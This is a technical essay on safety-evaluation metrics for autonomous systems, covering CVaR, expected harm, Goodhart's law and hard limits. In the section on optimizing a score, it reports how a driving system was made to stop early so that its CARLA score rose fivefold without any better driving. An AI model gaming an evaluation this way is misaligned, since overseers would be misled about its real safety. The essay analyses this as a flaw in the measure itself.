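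For a decision-maker who accepts all six axioms, a lower CVaR at every level is enough to rank one system as safer, because every measure that satisfies the axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) calls this weaker condition second-order dominance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) prefers second-order tests, arguing that first-order dominance neglects the tail. Strict first-order dominance covers the whole tail, so this objection applies only to relaxed first-order tests, which tolerate small violations that may lie in the tail.

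Dominance reduces how much an evaluator has to report more than how much they have to measure, because they must compare the whole curves to establish it. With 100 runs, a 95% confidence band around a curve extends about 14 percentage points either way, so a test of that size cannot establish dominance within the worst tenth of runs.

### All systems have the same severity mix

If event severity has the same distribution in every system, severe events are the same share of all events in each, so ranking the systems by event rate also ranks them by their rate of severe events. It also ranks them by expected harm, because expected harm is the event rate times the average severity, and the average severity is the same for every system.

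Tail measures of whole runs also require the assumption that events happen independently. Suppose one robot has 40 contacts with pedestrians per 1,000 deliveries and another has 20. An evaluator could imitate the second robot by deleting each of the first robot's contacts with probability 1/2. Deleting a contact never increases a run's total harm, so the second robot dominates the first, and the mean and CVaR rank the two robots the same way.

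When events cluster, a system with a lower event rate can have a worse tail, even if the severity mix is identical. Suppose two robots each make 100 deliveries, and every entry into a marked zone adds a penalty of 10. The first robot makes 30 entries, never more than one per delivery, so its CVaR at 0.1 (the mean penalty over the worst 10% of deliveries) is 10. The second makes 20 entries, all in a single delivery with a total penalty of 200, so its CVaR is 20.

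Even when two systems have different severity mixes, their event rates can be enough to tell which has fewer severe events, provided the evaluator can put a bound on the difference. If the severe share of events differs by at most a factor of $r$, and the event rates differ by more than a factor of $r$, the system with fewer events also has fewer severe ones. For example, human drivers had 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so Waymo's cars would also have had fewer serious crashes per mile unless their injury crashes were at least 5.6 times as likely to be serious.

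### The decision-maker cares only about expected harm

Let $r_k$ be the rate of events of kind $k$ and $w_k$ its severity weight. Expected harm is

$$H = \sum_k w_k\, r_k.$$

$H$ is enough on its own for a decision-maker who accepts the weights, counts ten events as exactly ten times as bad as one, and is indifferent to who is harmed and whether the harm comes all at once. For that decision-maker, any two systems with the same $H$ are equally good.

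The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives two kinds of argument for deciding by expected values, one of which appeals to the long run. Over millions of trips, a fleet's average harm per trip will almost certainly be close to its expected harm. If two fleets make the same number of trips, the one with the lower expected harm will therefore very probably do less harm in total.

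This argument assumes that the outcome of one trip does not affect the chances on another. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars has an independent one-in-1,000 chance per year of killing someone. The expected toll is one death a year, and ten or more in a year would be extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that the cars share a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a software fault that makes every car kill someone on the same day. The expected toll is still one death a year, but over 50 years there is a 95% chance of no deaths and a 5% chance of at least 1,000. The observed average number of deaths per year will not get close to one within any period that matters to the operator.

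The long-run argument also assumes that the harm from each outcome does not depend on what else happens. That assumption is false if 1,000 deaths in one day are worse than 1,000 deaths spread over many years, for instance because hospitals cannot treat so many casualties at once.

The other kind of argument doesn't rely on repetition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain axioms can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One of these axioms is also called independence. It requires that if you prefer gamble X to gamble Y, you also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to one between Y and Z, whatever Z is.

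The theorem does not require utility to be proportional to the number of deaths. If the decision-maker measures disutility by the square of the year's deaths, the fleet with independent failures scores about 2 and the fleet with the shared fault scores 1,000. The evaluator can still compare the fleets by one number, but needs the whole distribution of the yearly toll to calculate it.

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) defends expected disutility against a common alternative, which limits how often accidents of each size may happen. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) reproduces one of its examples, in which accidents that kill $n$ or more people may happen at most $1/n$ times a year. One system kills 10 people once every ten years, and another kills 100 people once a century, so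 each is at its limit. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with at least 10 deaths, while the combined limit for two systems is 0.2. The pair is therefore at only 55% of its limit, although neither system has become any safer.

A company could exploit this by pooling its systems. If the first system had 0.18 accidents a year, it would exceed its own limit by 80%, but together with the second system it would pass, because the pair would have 0.19 accidents a year against a combined limit of 0.2. Expected disutility avoids the problem because the totals for separate systems are added together. It also allows for a special aversion to large accidents, since the decision-maker can give an accident with 100 deaths more than ten times the weight of one with 10.

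Expected harm is still not enough for someone who cares how risk is spread among people. Suppose two people face one expected death between them. This could mean that one is certain to die, that a coin toss decides which one dies, or that a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. Someone who wants people to face equal risks will object to the first case, and someone who wants to avoid catastrophes will object to the last. *Evaluating life or death prospects* classifies rules that reflect such concerns instead of minimizing expected deaths. Koopman's requirement that no group of road users face substantially more risk than before is one practical example.

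### The score is far inside its limit

If no run cost is negative, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$, as noted earlier. A true mean of at most $\alpha$ times the budget therefore guarantees that CVaR is within budget, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a budget of 25 and a level of 0.1, this guarantee requires a mean of 2.5 or less.

The guarantee does not hold if costs can be negative. Suppose a developer gives the delivery robot a credit of 10 for each clean delivery. If 90 deliveries in 100 are clean and the other ten cost 100 each, the mean cost is (−900 + 1,000)/100 = 1, which is well within the margin, but CVaR at 0.1 is still 100.

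An average over several trained controllers can also be misleading. OQ-SAC's average of 2.4 on Walker2d is within the margin, but the one controller that failed in the tail must have had a mean of at least 2.83, a tenth of its CVaR.

A strict training target does not ensure a safety margin, because training may miss the target. Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah with mean-cost targets of 25, 10 and 5, and none of the three controllers was tail-safe. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a target of 10, but its return was 1,693, compared with an average of 2,868 for OQ-SAC.

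An evaluator who treats the margin as a requirement will also reject some acceptable systems. For example, PPO-Lagrangian had an average mean of 4.1 and an average CVaR of 15 on Ant, which is within budget even though the mean is outside the margin.

### The evaluator can estimate the score precisely enough

The guarantees above concern true values, but an evaluator has only estimates. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing an expected cost would take infinitely many runs, so researchers average over a finite number. If the evaluator is deciding whether to accept a system, the whole confidence interval for its score should lie on one side of the limit. If the evaluator is choosing between two systems, the confidence interval for the difference between their scores should exclude zero.

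Telling two systems apart can take many runs, even when the score is an ordinary mean. Suppose one campus robot spends 100 seconds in a marked zone on 10% of deliveries and another does so on 12%, so they average 10 and 12 seconds per delivery. The 95% margin of error on the difference falls to 2 seconds only after each robot has made about 1,900 deliveries. Testing both on the same routes and in the same weather would usually reduce that number.

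Rare disasters can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. Suppose a robot's loss is 0 on 999 runs in 1,000 and 10,000 on the other. Its true mean loss is 10 and its CVaR at 0.1 is 100. In most tests of 100 runs, every loss will be 0, so the estimated mean and the margin of error from the usual formula will also be 0.

A known maximum cost per run solves this problem. Suppose a run's cost cannot exceed 1,000. By the rule of three, 1,200 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is at most 0.25%. The mean cost is then at most 0.0025 × 1,000 = 2.5, which also satisfies the margin for the tail.

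Leaderboards often rank systems by differences too small for their scores to measure reliably. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, submitted identical driving systems to the CARLA leaderboard more than once and got scores that differed by over 1 point. In the same paper, removing redundant training data raised the score from 5.2 to 5.6. The change may well have helped, but the two scores can't establish that because the 0.4-point gain is smaller than the difference between identical submissions.

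### Why agreement can vanish once developers optimize the score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give it a mathematical form in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write a score as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is what people really want and $\xi$ is the error in the score. They then ask how well $M$ and $G$ correlate among only the systems with the highest scores.

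A system can get a high score because it is good or because its score contains a large error. The top scorers are mostly good systems if very large errors are rarer than very good systems, but mostly systems with large errors if the errors have the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between score and quality falls to zero among top scorers, so that further optimization is useless, and strong when the correlation turns negative, so that further optimization does harm.

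Under one proposed rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.99 across all systems justifies selecting the top 14% by score but no smaller group, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. If both quality and errors follow normal curves, a correlation of 0.99 has an estimated limit of roughly the top one in 50 billion. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a high correlation alone how far developers can optimize a score before it fails.

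These results assume that the error is unrelated to real quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and constructs a case in which errors are large when quality is low, so maximizing the score minimizes quality.

Choosing the system with the best test score can mean choosing a more dangerous one. Suppose a developer has 1,000 controllers. Half cause 5 units of harm on every run. The other half cause none, except in about one run in 1,000, when they cause 10,000 units. The second group is more dangerous both on average (10 units per run against 5) and in the worst case. But in a test of 100 runs each, about 450 of its 500 members will cause no harm, so a developer who picks the lowest measured mean will pick one of them.

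Zimmerlin and colleagues measured the effect of optimization in simulated driving. Under CARLA's original formula, if a car completes a fraction $x$ of a route of length $L$ and infractions multiply its score by $I$ per kilometre, its expected driving score is roughly

$$100\,x\,I^{Lx}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point, $x = -1/(L \ln I)$. For their system, $I$ was about 0.43 and $L$ about 10.3 kilometres, so the best stopping point was 11.5% of the way along the route, or 1.18 kilometres. They programmed the car to stop after 1.5 kilometres.

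| | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Without early stopping | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| With early stopping | 11.5% | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold although the car drove no better, as the researchers acknowledge. They proposed replacing the formula with $100\,x\,I$, which always rises as the car drives further. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) also uses the new formula on long routes.

Robot navigation results suggest a similar problem with the mean. On PointGoal1, only CPO met the mean budget, but three methods that missed it had lower CVaRs. The methods differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that lowering the mean did not lower the tail with it.

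### Choosing a system and finding its faults

A score can be enough to choose a system but of little use for repairing it, because many different sets of faults produce the same score.

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested their driving system, TF++, on 220 short routes, each with one dangerous situation. Its driving score was 84.2, compared with 64.2 for the next best learned system, so anyone choosing between them by that score would take TF++. But TF++ succeeded only 40% of the time when it had to give way, while two older systems succeeded 50% of the time. Every figure in that category is a multiple of 10, which suggests about ten routes, so the difference may be a single route. Part of the reason for the low result was that TF++ had no rear camera and could not tell an emergency vehicle from an ordinary one by laser scanner alone. The overall score would not have led anyone to add a rear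 camera.

Pedestrian collisions led the team to another fault. TF++ learned by imitating a rule-based driver that slowed down for pedestrians even while parked vehicles hid them, so the learner could not see what it was supposed to react to. When the researchers made the rule-based driver brake later, once the pedestrian was visible, the learner's pedestrian collisions fell to about a quarter of their previous level. The rule-based driver's own pedestrian collision rate did not change, so a safety score for that driver would not have shown that its early braking was a problem for the learner.

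### One score with hard limits on the others

A decision-maker can keep a single score for ranking and turn the other metrics into conditions that a system must meet. For example:

$$\text{minimize } \bar C \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \le d_{\text{tail}} \ \text{ and } \ \lambda_{\text{severe}} \le \ell.$$

Here $d_{\text{tail}}$ is the budget for the worst tenth of runs and $\ell$ is the highest acceptable rate of severe events. Training methods with a safety budget have the same form, but they use return as the score and limit mean cost.

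Limits prevent trade-offs that a weighted sum would allow. A planner that improves comfort enough to offset additional crashes in NAVSIM's average would still fail a limit on its overall crash rate.

In difficult cases, the choice then depends on the CVaR limit. Suppose that, at level 0.1, system A has a CVaR of 10 and system B has a CVaR of 15. With a limit of 12, only A is eligible. With a limit of 20, both are eligible, and B is chosen for its lower mean. The decision-maker still has to judge how bad the worst runs are allowed to be, but states that judgment in units of run cost and can publish it before the test.

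Hard limits also have faults. A system with a CVaR of 25.1 fails a limit of 25 even if it is far better than its rivals in every other respect. Developers get no credit for improving a metric that is already within its limit. Adding limits also raises the chance of rejecting a safe system by bad luck. If a safe system has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

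Sometimes no system meets all the limits. None of the navigation controllers that Tetteh and Fleming tested kept its tail risk within the limit, so the rule would select none of them. Selecting none is right if the developer can choose not to deploy a robot. If a robot has to be deployed, the developer needs a second rule for choosing the least bad one.

A limit can also be set relative to an existing system. Chittepu and colleagues train a language model to be helpful while requiring its distribution of harm to improve on a reference model's by a set amount. In their tests, the model's answers were less harmful than those produced under a limit on average harm, and its helpfulness was competitive. But their basic formula counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations. With A as the reference, B improves by 1.9 and would meet a requirement of 1.5, even though its bad run causes 15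 times as much harm as any of A's. They also offer a version that gives more weight to the worst outcomes, which would reduce B's measured improvement.

### A test for replacing a panel

An evaluator who wants to drop a panel can check what the change would do to real decisions:

1. Fix the decision, including any limits, before looking at the results.
2. Keep only the serious candidates, meaning those that someone might actually choose.
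3. Count the verdicts that change when the score replaces the panel.
4. Repeat the count with allowance for uncertainty in each figure.
5. Let developers optimize the score, then count again with fresh data.

Agreement between two metrics should be counted in both directions. In the highway data that Singh and colleagues analyzed, 98% of the moments that a strict metric rated as safe were also safe by a more lenient one, but only 35% of the moments that the lenient metric rated as safe were also safe by the strict one. The strict metric could therefore replace the lenient one as a test of safety, but not the other way round.

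Tetteh and Fleming's main comparison of three training methods on eight tasks gives 24 results for testing whether one number can replace a panel. Suppose the panel consists of the mean and CVaR at 0.1, and a method is accepted for a task only if both are within a budget of 25.

| Mean cost | Results | Tail within budget | Tail over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Between 2.5 and 25 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
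| Over 25 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The mean and the tail agree on 22 of the 24 results, or 92%. However, 19 of those agreements, the ones in the top and bottom rows, are arithmetically guaranteed. The two measures could have disagreed only on the five results in the middle row, and they did on two of them.

Results that fail on the mean would be rejected with or without the panel, so the panel matters only for the ten that pass. Two of those ten (20%) fail in the tail, and a developer who relied on the mean alone would wrongly accept them. With so few results, a 95% interval for that share runs from about 3% to 56%. Both failures are on PointPush1, where the robots earned almost no return, so a developer who also required useful work would reject them. The remaining eight pass on both measures.

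These figures are averages over three or five training runs (seeds), so a method can have a good average even if one of its controllers is bad. Tetteh and Fleming accept a method only if every one of its controllers is tail-safe. Applying the same rule to the mean leaves nine passing methods and excludes OQ-SAC on PointPush1. Its three CVaRs average 204 with a standard deviation of 139, so the largest must be at least $204 + 139/\sqrt{2} \approx 302$, and that controller's mean must be at least 30.

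Four of the nine then fail in the tail: PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper and on Ant, SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, and OQ-SAC on Walker2d. OQ-SAC had the highest average return of the three methods on Walker2d, so a requirement for useful work would not remove it.

The count changes if a developer only needs to pick one method for each task. The method with the lowest mean also has the lowest CVaR on six of the eight tasks. On PointButton1, the methods with the lowest mean and the lowest CVaR differ by only 3 units of CVaR, far less than the variation between training runs. On PointGoal2, where the two rankings are exact opposites, a developer choosing by mean would pick the method with the highest CVaR.

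The data only partly cover the effect of optimization. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian both trained against the mean, but nobody then selected among many controllers by their measured means. A developer could do so by training 50 controllers for a task, keeping the one with the lowest mean in a 100-run test, and measuring its mean and tail again on new runs. New runs are needed because the selection favors controllers that happened to avoid their worst failures in the original 100.
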